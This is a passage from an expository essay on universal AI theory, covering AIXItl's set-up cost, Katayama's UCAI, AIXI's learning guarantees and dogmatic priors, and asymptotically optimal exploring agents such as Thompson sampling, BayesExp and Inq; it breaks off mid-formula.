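The proof is that any such p is on the list after the set-up phase, and AIXItl always adopts the highest claim on the list, so its claim is never below that of p. The set-up phase checks 2^(l_P) strings in O(l_P²) steps each, so it takes O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) steps in total. In each cycle, about 2^l programs run for t steps each. AIXItl's code is very short because only the three parameters have to be written into it.

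AIXItl takes far more than t steps per cycle, so it doesn't belong to the class of programs it outperforms. It is guaranteed to perform as well as the best provable program in that class, but it needs about 2^l times as much computation.

However, the theorem is about claims, and high claims do not ensure high rewards. Suppose that program A has a long plan worth 100 and can justify a claim of 90 in the first cycle. In the second cycle, the plan is still worth 100, but A can justify a claim of only 10 within its t steps. Program B, which does not use the plan, claims 20. AIXItl switches to B and may end up with 20. Neither program overrated itself, because A's claim of 90 was for the reward from following A to the end.

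The time limit can have a similar effect. Step 1 accepts a proof about a program even if the program sometimes needs more than t steps. Step 3 then cuts the program off, perhaps halfway through the plan its claim depended on.

Hutter discusses a related difficulty, which is that a program may steer the environment towards situations that suit its own abilities and from which other programs may be unable to continue. He points out that taking over another player's chess game is usually very hard, whereas changing players between games is easy. He therefore expects no problem where life consists of separate episodes. In a single long project, the order based on claims is a much weaker guide to the reward.

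Another open question is how close AIXItl comes to AIXI as its limits l, t and l_P grow. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, states that its behaviour converges to that of AIXI. In the later text, he only expects this to happen "in some sense". The two can't always end up choosing the same action. AIXItl's action is computable for any values of these limits, so AIXI would then be limit computable, and Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI as usually defined is not. Convergence in value is more plausible, because different actions can have equal value.

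### The set-up time in years

The set-up time can be roughly estimated by setting the constant hidden in O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) to 1 and assuming a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the arithmetic speed of the fastest supercomputers.

| Proof length l_P | Steps | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 69 minutes |
| 70 bits | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 67 days |
| 80 bits | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 245 years |
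| 90 bits | 1.0 × 10³¹ | about 320,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | about 400 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster would allow for proofs about ten bits longer in the same time.

Useful proofs are far longer than this. A proof of VA(p) ends with the formula VA(p), which contains the complete code of p. The formula must also define V(p), which involves a universal machine, the weights of all programs and the rewards. The rest of the proof must show that p's value estimates are valid for every possible history. Hutter notes that l_P is typically much larger than the length of VA(p), which is at least the length of p.

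For a one-kilobyte program, the set-up would take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ steps even if the proof contained only the program's code. The set-up exceeds 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, Schmidhuber's limit for meaningful constants, once the proof is longer than about 482 bits.

Each cycle also takes an enormous amount of computation, but much less than the set-up. With l = 40 and t = 1,000,000, a cycle takes at most about 1.1 seconds on the same computer. With l = 60, it may take 13 days. The running time over k cycles is k · 2^l · t, which grows linearly with k, so O-notation drops the constant set-up time. Hutter gives this as a limitation of his result, because for any reasonable k the set-up takes much longer than all the cycles that follow. In the example with l = 40 and l_P = 100, the set-up takes as long as about 10¹⁶ cycles.

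The factor 2^l is only an upper bound, because only programs with a proof are on the list. But with l_P = 70, a proof about a 40-bit program would have only 30 bits left for the definition of V(p) and all the reasoning. A set-up phase short enough to complete would therefore probably find no proofs, and AIXItl would have no programs to run.

In 2000, Hutter argued that a direct implementation of AIXItl might succeed in toy environments such as prisoner problems, because Levin search has the same factor 2^l and had been applied successfully to a variety of problems. This comparison covers AIXItl's running time after set-up but leaves out the set-up phase itself, which Levin search doesn't need because it can check each answer directly. Hutter later wrote more cautiously that an implementation is possible "at best" in toy environments.

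Hutter's example of a message encrypted with RSA shows how much the set-up is supposed to achieve. The public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the message quickly. Decryption is easy for AIXI because its computing time is unlimited. Hutter says that AIXItl could, in theory, find the primes once and for all if its "offset time" were long enough, but that no practical offset time would be enough. AIXItl could succeed with a candidate that has one of the primes written into its code and obtains the other by division. For a 2,048-bit key, that prime has about 1,024 bits, and the proof about the candidate must be longer still, so the set-up takes more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

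Hutter suggests using genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers to find programs and proofs more cleverly, and says that the method behind Hsearch can remove the factor 2^l in exchange for an even larger additive constant. He admits that this seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", since a search that could quickly find good policies and proofs about them would itself need to be very intelligent. He still considers reducing AI to a question of computation to be progress. That is a reasonable view for a theory of what intelligence is, but the reduction doesn't provide a program that anyone can run.

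### Good programs that lose

AIXItl may fail to select a good program even when the set-up is complete. A program that finds excellent actions but can't support them with a high claim loses to a mediocre program that can. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any program finds good actions without some way of justifying them. But he concedes that the program may be unable to turn its justification into a reasonable estimate of V(p) in the available time.

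The concession seems more important than the doubt. A strong chess player usually has a fairly good idea of who is winning, which is a kind of justification but not a proven lower bound on a weighted sum over all computable worlds. To compete in AIXItl, the player would have to turn that idea into such a bound in every cycle, within the same t steps it has for choosing a move. AIXItl never runs some programs for which VA(p) is true, because VA(p) has no proof or only proofs longer than l_P.

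Hutter compares AIXItl with human thinking. People also consider several possible reactions, estimate the consequences as well as they can in a limited time, and choose the best, but without rigorous proofs or trying every possible behaviour. Hutter considers AIXItl equal to people in the quality of its actions and inferior only in computing time. Equal quality requires limits large enough to include a provable counterpart of whatever a person does, and nobody knows how long the proof for such a program would be.

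### Katayama's computable variant

Most of the set-up is a search for proofs, so an agent that needs no proofs could begin to act immediately. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) proposes a family of such agents, called Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI). UCAI returns to a mixture over environments but sets no limit on their length and no fixed limit on their computing time.

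UCAI avoids endless computations by using a programming language in which every valid program eventually stops, such as a typed lambda calculus. These languages can't express everything that a Turing machine can compute, but they can imitate any Turing machine that has a time limit, however large.

There are still infinitely many programs to consider, so UCAI calculates the value of each action digit by digit. Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that UCAI has covered programs with 99.9 per cent of the total weight. The remaining programs can add at most 0.001 to the value of any action. If the best action is already ahead by more than 0.001, UCAI can ignore the remaining programs.

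Adding 0.01010… to 0.00101… in ordinary binary gives 0.01111…, but a carry from a much later digit could still change the first digit after the point to 1. Katayama therefore allows the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that later digits can correct the sum without changing earlier digits. He proves that UCAI can compute the value of every action to any desired precision.

Choosing between two actions of exactly equal value remains impossible, because comparing two identical infinite strings of digits never ends. Leike and Hutter handled such ties by accepting nearly optimal actions. Katayama instead lowers the weight of each program by a tiny random fraction, for instance less than 2^(−64). Exact ties then have probability zero, so UCAI can compute its action with probability 1 if it has a source of ideal random bits.

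The claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl relies on a doubtful description of AIXItl. AIXItl limits the length and computing time only of its policies. The value V(p) that these policies are meant to estimate covers all computable environments, including those that no terminating language can express. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length and computing time of candidate environments, but that description fits the mixture of small, fast environments that Hutter considered and rejected. UCAI does include more environments than that mixture.

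Katayama replies to this kind of concern that the real world doesn't have to complete an arbitrarily long computation within a single cycle, because it can imitate a Turing machine over many cycles, keeping the tape's contents between them. This is a fair defence of the narrower class of worlds, but it doesn't show that UCAI acts better than AIXItl.

UCAI has neither a proof length l_P nor a set-up phase that depends on it, but it also has no stated bound on the time per cycle. A program that always stops may still run for longer than the age of the universe. UCAI also plans by brute force over all sequences of actions and responses up to its horizon, so Hutter's remark about chess applies to it too. It skips calculations that can't affect the choice of action, but Katayama describes the time saved as "unpredictable". UCAI is particularly slow when two actions are equally good, because their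 values may differ only through the random changes to the weights, and it then has to calculate more than 64 binary digits to find the difference.

If each cycle has a deadline, Katayama suggests that UCAI compare the digits it has by then and choose at random among the actions that are still tied. He still expects it to outperform AIXItl, because it can divide the available time freely among the programs and skip long ones when short ones are enough to decide. He gives no theorem or experiment for this. He also concedes that UCAI has to simulate the environment many times in every cycle, although its computer is unlikely to be as parallel as the world it simulates.

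In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computing time as AIXItl. If UCAI stops at point x in the stream of possible environments, its computing time contains a factor of 2^x, and Rathi thinks x would have to be large to simulate a human's surroundings. He describes AIXItl as limiting environments and doesn't mention its set-up phase, so his conclusion applies only to the computing time per cycle.

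## What AIXI is and is not guaranteed to learn

AIXItl and UCAI need computing time to achieve their guarantees. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it needs no set-up phase and chooses every action instantly. It still has to learn what kind of world it is in, and it makes mistakes while learning. The number of mistakes depends largely on whether its actions affect what it observes.

### Prediction alone

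The easiest case is pure prediction, where the agent guesses the next item of a sequence and its guesses don't affect what follows. Solomonoff's predictor does this with the same kind of weighted programs as AIXI. Suppose the sequence consists of bits and the shortest program that prints it is K bits long. The predictor always guesses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight. When it is wrong, those programs held at least half of the remaining weight and are all discarded, so each mistake at least halves the remaining weight. That weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest program for the true sequence, which is never discarded. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes. If the program has 1,000 bits, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and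 Hutter, 2015) gives the same bound.

Many sequences are partly random, like the weather. In that case, let μ be the true probabilities and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes them. Solomonoff proved that the predictor's probabilities ξ approach the true ones:

expected sum over all steps of (ξ − μ)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where ξ and μ stand for the probabilities of the next bit being 0. For K(μ) = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 347 plus the constant. A step at which ξ is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so errors of this size or larger can occur at only about 35,000 steps on average, ignoring the constant.

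Hutter derived a similar bound for the number of wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows μ makes L wrong guesses on average, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most

2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L · ln 2 · K(μ))

more. Suppose again that K(μ) is 1,000 and that even the informed predictor is wrong a fifth of the time. After 5 million guesses, it has made a million mistakes, and Solomonoff's predictor has made at most about 54,000 more, or 1.1 per cent of all guesses. After 500 million guesses, the difference is at most 0.11 per cent. Hutter considers the problem of sequence prediction solved, apart from computing time, and these bounds support him.

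### What changes when the agent acts

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. For example, someone who always eats at the same restaurant learns a lot about its food but nothing about the food next door.

Hutter showed that ξ also converges to μ for an agent, but only along the history that its own actions produce. This doesn't ensure accurate predictions for the actions it didn't take, which it also needs to choose well. Hutter calls an environment "uniform" if the errors for untried actions shrink along with the errors for the chosen one. In such environments, and with a limited horizon, AIXI's choices approach those of an agent that knows μ, provided that near-ties between actions matter little. But he admits that some relevant environments are not uniform.

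As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. Leike and Hutter call this on-policy convergence. AIXI may therefore end up with an accurate estimate of a poor policy's value but no good estimate of a better policy's value.

### HeavenHell

Hutter's example HeavenHell consists of two environments, each with two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, choosing 0 in the first cycle leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Later actions make no difference.

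An agent that knows its environment earns m over a life of m cycles. An agent that doesn't know it, AIXI included, must still choose a first action, and in one of the two environments that action leaves it with nothing. Choosing by coin toss would earn m/2 on average in either environment, which is still m/2 less than the informed agent earns.

Both environments have very short programs, so K(μ) is tiny, which would guarantee that a predictor makes very few mistakes. In HeavenHell the loss grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime, so no bound that depends only on K(μ) can hold. The agent learns which environment it is in as soon as it receives the first reward, but by then it can't use this knowledge.

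Hutter suggests instead comparing AIXI's action in each cycle with what an informed agent would do in the same situation, and counting each difference as one wrong decision. By this count, AIXI makes at most one wrong decision in HeavenHell. Hutter considers this fairer, since AIXI had too little information to choose correctly. It is a reasonable way to judge how well an agent learns, but if utility is the sum of rewards, the loss is still the full m.

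### OnlyOne with a 40-bit action

Nothing irreversible happens in OnlyOne, the earlier example where only one of N possible actions earns a reward. If the right action is a 40-bit code, an agent without any hint may fail 2⁴⁰ − 1 times (about 1.1 × 10¹²) before finding it. At one attempt per second, this takes about 35,000 years. If the code is random, the search takes half as long on average.

Hutter considers only codes that have no short description, so K(μ) is about 40 bits, apart from a constant. If the environment displayed the code bit by bit, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 40 mistakes, again apart from a constant, because each wrong guess about a bit eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. A wrong guess at the whole code eliminates only one possibility in a trillion, so the bound on the number of mistakes rises from about K(μ) to about 2^K(μ).

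No agent can do better in the worst case, so Hutter doesn't see this as a weakness of AIXI. But he notes that the bound guarantees nothing useful in practice, because he is interested in lives much shorter than 2^K(μ) cycles. In the 40-bit example, an agent that lives for 10¹² cycles may never receive any reward. If it lives for 10¹⁵ cycles, it loses at most about 0.1 per cent of the possible reward.

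Information can greatly reduce the number of failures. If the agent first reads a note that contains 30 of the 40 bits, only 2¹⁰ codes are left, and it fails at most 1,023 times. In general, the bound depends on the complexity of the environment given everything the agent has already seen. Hutter suggests that even a bound as large as 2^K(μ) can become useful if the agent receives enough information about its environment early on, in any form.

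### The self-optimising theorem

Since no agent can do well in both versions of HeavenHell, it makes sense to ask how AIXI's method performs where success is possible. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) answers this question for any finite or countable class of environments. Each environment ν in the class has a positive weight w_ν, and the weights add up to 1. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture of these environments. AIXI is the special case where the class contains all computable environments and simpler ones have greater weight.

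Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if, as the lifetime m grows, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an informed agent in every environment of the class. He proves that if the class admits any self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising.

The proof is short. Suppose that some policy never loses more than Δ in total compared with an informed agent, whichever environment of the class it is in. Its average loss, weighted over all environments, is then at most Δ as well. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted reward, so its weighted loss can't be larger. Its loss in the true environment μ contributes to this average with the weight w_μ. Therefore

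loss of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ Δ / w_μ.

If Δ grows more slowly than m, the loss per cycle tends to zero. The theorem also covers cases where the rate of convergence differs between environments.

The factor 1/w_μ is another constant that disappears in the limit. With weights like AIXI's, it is about 2^K(μ), so for an environment with K(μ) = 40 bits the loss could be up to a trillion times Δ. This is an upper bound, and the Bayes-optimal policy may do far better.

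Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the last observation, called the state, and the agent's action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. He describes a simple self-optimising policy for an agent that lives m cycles. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) cycles, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the policy that is best under those estimates. In a life of a million cycles, it would act at random for about 10,000. Its loss per cycle falls at least as fast as m^(−1/3), multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment.

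This constant can also be large. Hutter estimates how often random actions will produce each possible transition between states. With 10 states, two actions and a probability of at least one half for each possible transition, the estimate guarantees an average of only about one occurrence in 10 million cycles. With 20 states, it guarantees only about one in 2 × 10¹³ cycles. Hutter did not try to optimise this policy, and there are faster ways to explore, but the theorem doesn't exclude such delays.

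Hutter proves a similar theorem for agents that discount future rewards, using a single policy that doesn't depend on a lifetime chosen in advance. To apply it to ergodic processes, he requires the horizon to grow without limit as the agent ages. Weights such as 1/k² meet this requirement, but geometric discounting doesn't because its horizon stays the same length.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself. The class of all computable environments includes both versions of HeavenHell, so no policy is self-optimising for this class. The theorem doesn't apply even if AIXI is in an ergodic process, because Hutter's guarantee is for an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes. Such an agent has excluded traps from the start, while AIXI still gives weight to worlds where trying something new would be disastrous.

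### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal for any class of environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes that average.

His stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, means that if another policy does better than AIXI in some environments, its weighted gains there can't exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. For example, suppose a policy loses one unit of reward in a 10-bit environment and gains in a 20-bit environment. The 10-bit environment has 1,024 times as much weight, so the gain is at most 1,024 units.

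Hutter regarded ordinary Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement. Leike and Hutter later showed that it is no requirement at all when the class contains all computable environments, because every policy meets it. Take a policy that always presses the same button, and suppose that a cleverer policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. At some point, the two policies must choose different actions after the same history. One can then construct an environment that

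- produces exactly this history up to that point, whatever the agent does, and
- from then on gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses the usual button, and 0 forever if it does anything else.

The button-presser does better in this environment, so the cleverer policy doesn't beat it everywhere. The same argument works for any policy, even an incomputable one, because the environment only has to store one finite history and one action, then reward that action and punish any other. These environments are so simple that every policy is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes of environments.

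### Hutter's expectation and Orseau's results

Despite HeavenHell, Hutter claimed in his 2003 overview that AIXI can asymptotically learn every relevant problem if its horizon grows without limit. He meant that the share of wrong decisions, counted one by one as described above, tends to zero. He said "relevant" because he wasn't sure whether some strange environments might be exceptions. He named universal optimality as his main claim about AIXI. He expected it to hold and thought a proof might be feasible, but he had not proved it.

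Two papers by Laurent Orseau, from 2010 and 2013, went against this expectation. According to Leike and Hutter, he showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its initial weights, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct them.

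Suppose, for example, that AIXI discounts geometrically with γ = 0.99 and has a lever that reliably gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. A second lever might give 1, but testing it takes ten cycles without reward, which means forgoing about 4.8 units of discounted reward. If the second lever is better, AIXI gains about 45 units, so it should run the test only if the probability of this is above roughly 11 per cent. If AIXI puts the probability at 5 per cent, it keeps pulling the first lever. Its observations while doing so don't change that estimate, and the effective horizon under geometric discounting is the same at every age, so the calculation is the same in every later cycle.

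If the second lever does give a reward of 1, AIXI's value stays at 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while the best attainable value is about 0.9. The difference never shrinks. AIXI's decision is still correct given its probabilities, and in most worlds it would also turn out to be correct.

One could still defend the original claim by arguing that the exceptions in Hutter's qualification are irrelevant. Leike and Hutter therefore asked whether AIXI at least succeeds in familiar kinds of problem, such as sequence prediction, ergodic Markov decision processes or bandits (rows of slot machines with unknown chances of winning). They concluded that AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in any of these without further assumptions about the universal machine.

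### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's prior, the initial weights it gives to programs, depends on the universal machine that runs them, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter construct a prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, because it expects a worse outcome if it deviates. The following description of the construction measures value on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold ε of 0.01 as an example.

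1. Start with an ordinary mixture ξ of all computable environments.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, every reward is 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture that gives weight ½ to ν and weight ε/2, or 0.005, to ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is universal too.
4. Let AIXI act on the new mixture. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. AIXI continues to assign a probability of about 99 per cent to ν and 1 per cent to ξ.
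5. Compare the options. Deviating from π leads to hell with a probability of 99 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, its value is at most 1, so its expected value is below 0.01. Following π is better whenever its expected value under ξ is above 0.01.

AIXI therefore follows π and never finds out whether hell exists. It would deviate only if it expected almost no reward from π, because it would then have little to lose. It would follow a policy that earned 2 per cent of the possible reward forever, even if a single different action would make the other 98 per cent available.

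A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at sequence prediction, where Solomonoff's predictor does well. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. The true sequence doesn't react to AIXI's guesses, but AIXI assigns a high probability to worlds where deviating from π leads to punishment. The problem disappears if AIXI looks only one cycle ahead, because future punishment then can't deter it. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing any slot machine that sometimes pays out, however rarely.

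For a finite life of m cycles, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which AIXI rates all policies as equally good. The prior uses a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All ways of scrambling have the same weight, so AIXI calculates that its actions make no difference on average, and its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine is artificial, because even its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m cycles.

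### Why the choice of machine matters

The choice of machine makes only a limited difference to Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, if a c-bit interpreter lets machine A run machine B's programs, the complexity of any object on A is at most c bits greater than on B. Similarly, in prediction, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes by a constant. A 100-bit interpreter adds at most 100 to the bound for a sequence without randomness.

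In the dogmatic example with ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its former weight. A factor of 200 is fewer than eight bits, so it would add at most eight mistakes to the bound for Solomonoff's predictor. The same change can make AIXI follow a bad policy for its entire life. Unlike a predictor, AIXI can avoid the evidence that would correct its weights, and a dogmatic prior gives it a reason to do so. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

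They also examine what this means for a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI does. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which its score is close to the highest. Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to one world of the HeavenHell type, so that every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. An agent is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest score on this measure, so that property also depends on the machine.

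AIXItl has the same problem, because its candidate programs have to prove lower bounds on V(p), which uses the same weights as AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior above, no candidate that deviates from π could prove a value of 0.01 or more, even if deviating were best. A longer set-up phase would find more proofs about V(p) but would not correct the weights in it.

### Natural machines and optimality by construction

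AIXI can be defended on the grounds that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and suggest that the examples can help in the search for a natural one. Their theorems show that bad machines exist, but not how common they are or whether an ordinary programming language would cause similar trouble. As Leike and Hutter describe it, Orseau's result doesn't depend on a maliciously chosen machine.

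"Natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a stable probability for each universal machine from how easily the machines can simulate one another, but no such probabilities exist. One could also require that a natural machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short interpreters. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lives, because one of the interpreters needs m bits, but not the dogmatic prior for a simple policy like doing nothing. Leike and Hutter estimate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits if ε is 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. Even then, somebody would still have to choose the reference machine.

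Hutter had already defended AIXI differently in his overview, by regarding it as "optimal by construction". He compares it with the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems, which assumes that every chance of winning between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely and then maximises expected reward. Many people call that solution optimal, although it can't be best for every possible set of slot machines. On this view, comparing AIXI with an informed agent measures only how much harder the task is when the environment is unknown, so neither HeavenHell nor OnlyOne would count against AIXI.

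This defence seems right but limited. An agent has to start with some prior, and given that prior, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's. But everything else then depends on the prior. People accept the uniform prior for slot machines because it seems fair and easy to understand, whereas AIXI's weights cover all computable worlds, and nobody can inspect them for something like a dogma. Leike and Hutter also note that their construction affects Bayesian agents generally, not just AIXI, if one may choose their weights freely. A notable exception is ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon.

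Recent accounts still present AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, by Hutter, Legg, Orseau and colleagues, credits AIXI with the highest expected reward under its prior and with the data efficiency of Solomonoff's predictor, which makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments.

According to this account, AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting rewards, because useful information raises expected future reward, and it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. But AIXI can also stop while it is still uncertain. In the lever example, it never checks the 5 per cent chance that another lever is better, because the test would give up too much reward. With a dogmatic prior, it never tests whether hell exists, because it expects the test to be ruinous. In both cases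 AIXI balances exploration and reward correctly according to its prior, and more time does not bring it closer to the best policy.

Leike and Hutter still think that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but they call it a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Adding an exploration component can reduce this dependence, but it makes the agent take actions that it expects to lower its reward or be dangerous.

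## Agents that explore until they are asymptotically optimal

AIXI can stop testing alternatives while it is still uncertain, because it expects a further test to lose more reward than it gains. Several other agents go on testing even when this lowers their expected reward. As a result, they come close to the best attainable value in every computable environment, which AIXI does not always do.

### What the two definitions compare

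Strong asymptotic optimality, as defined by Lattimore and Hutter, requires the difference V* − V between the best value attainable from the present history and the policy's value to tend to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average of this difference over all cycles to tend to zero. If the agent or the environment involves chance, the limit must hold with probability 1. The definitions divide each value by the discount weight remaining at time t, because otherwise all values would shrink to zero over time and every policy would qualify.

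*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better machine with probability tending to 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep choosing the worse one in cycles 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because these cycles are a share of all cycles that tends to zero.

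Neither form depends on what the agent has already lost, so an agent that chooses hell in HeavenHell or destroys itself in its first cycle is still strongly optimal.

### What deterministic agents cannot achieve

Lattimore and Hutter proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They assumed that the agent is deterministic too.

For any computable discount, no such agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In the proof, the agent goes up or down in each cycle, and earns 0.5 for up and nothing for down. The value of a strongly optimal agent must approach 0.5, so from some cycle T on, it never goes down for a stretch that carries a quarter of its remaining discount weight, which is 29 cycles for γ = 0.99. A second environment is identical until T, but there such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1 for every further step down. The agent never goes down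 long enough to unlock this reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or below. Always going down from any cycle after T would be worth about 0.75, so the agent's value always falls short of the optimum by at least about 0.25.

No computable agent is even weakly optimal. An environment can contain a copy of the agent's program, compute its next action, and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent earns nothing, although the best attainable value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent with a source of random bits could do better, but they thought it unlikely. An environment that instead computes the probability of each action and rewards the less likely one seems to rule this out. With two actions, the agent earns at most about half the possible reward.

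They don't consider this result fatal. Such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and the world is not generally set up to defeat one particular program. But the result could be a real problem if the environment contains another learning agent.

No agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal under the discount 1/(k(k+1)). An agent with this discount looks further ahead as it ages, so it may need to go down in every cycle from t to 2t to unlock a better reward. By the end, such a test has taken up half of the agent's life. If the agent keeps running these tests, its average value never approaches the optimum, and if it stops, it may miss the reward.

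Leike (2016) stresses in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the results about strong optimality and growing horizons hold only for deterministic policies. A random policy can explore with probability 1/t in cycle t. This probability tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still explores infinitely often. The value V is an expectation over the agent's future random choices, so a small chance of exploring reduces it only slightly. When a deterministic agent starts a test, its value falls by the full amount of reward that the test gives up.

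### Rare bursts of random actions

Lattimore and Hutter also constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, with probability 1, if it discounts geometrically. It works through a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t cycles in which it chooses actions by coin toss.

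The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely often. Suppose it settled on a wrong model and kept missing a better plan. Only the part of the plan within the agent's horizon matters, and the bursts eventually become longer than this horizon. Sooner or later, the coin tosses would match that part of the plan exactly, and the outcome would contradict the wrong model. Exploration takes up a smaller and smaller share of the agent's time.

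This can take an extremely long time. Suppose a lever gives a reward only after ten pulls in a row, as in the earlier example. Ten coin tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing these pulls, and the bursts become rarer over time. With natural logarithms, the expected number of complete tests doesn't reach one until about cycle 10²³. At a million cycles per second, that is more than three billion years.

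Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts, but they did not prove this.

### Thompson sampling and BayesExp

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between slot machines, explores more purposefully. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the toy case where a 12-bit program has eight times the weight of a 15-bit one, AIXI always goes right, while a Thompson sampling agent goes left in eight of nine draws on average.

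The weight of the true environment never tends to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns the best policy for it. It also draws wrong environments in which it expects even more reward, and it discards them when the reward fails to appear. A dogmatic prior can't prevent this exploration. If an environment with a hell has 99 per cent of the weight, about one draw in a hundred still comes from the remaining environments, and the agent may then take an action that AIXI would never risk.

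*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike and colleagues, proves that under Thompson sampling the expected value of V* − V tends to zero for any countable class of environments, including those that are random or have traps. Equivalently, the chance that V falls short of V* by more than any fixed amount tends to zero. This third version of the guarantee is called asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent that is certain to make a serious mistake in cycles 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be weakly optimal, but it isn't optimal in mean. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal.

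BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike revised, separates exploration from earning rewards. Before each exploration phase, it calculates how much it expects to learn. The measure is the information gain, the sum over all environments of

new weight × log(new weight / old weight).

If an experiment decides between two equally likely environments, the expected information gain is 1 bit. If one of them already has 99 per cent of the weight, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits. BayesExp explores for a whole horizon whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which it gradually lowers. If the initial weights have finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the exploration phases become rarer. Between phases, BayesExp predicts the results of all its possible actions almost correctly. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, but a fixed exploration phase can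 still make its value drop sharply, however late the phase occurs.

### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which avoids these drops by never committing to a whole phase. Inq was the first agent proved strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

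For every length m, Inq works out the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which the authors call an expedition. An expedition can begin in any cycle. In each cycle, Inq takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain },

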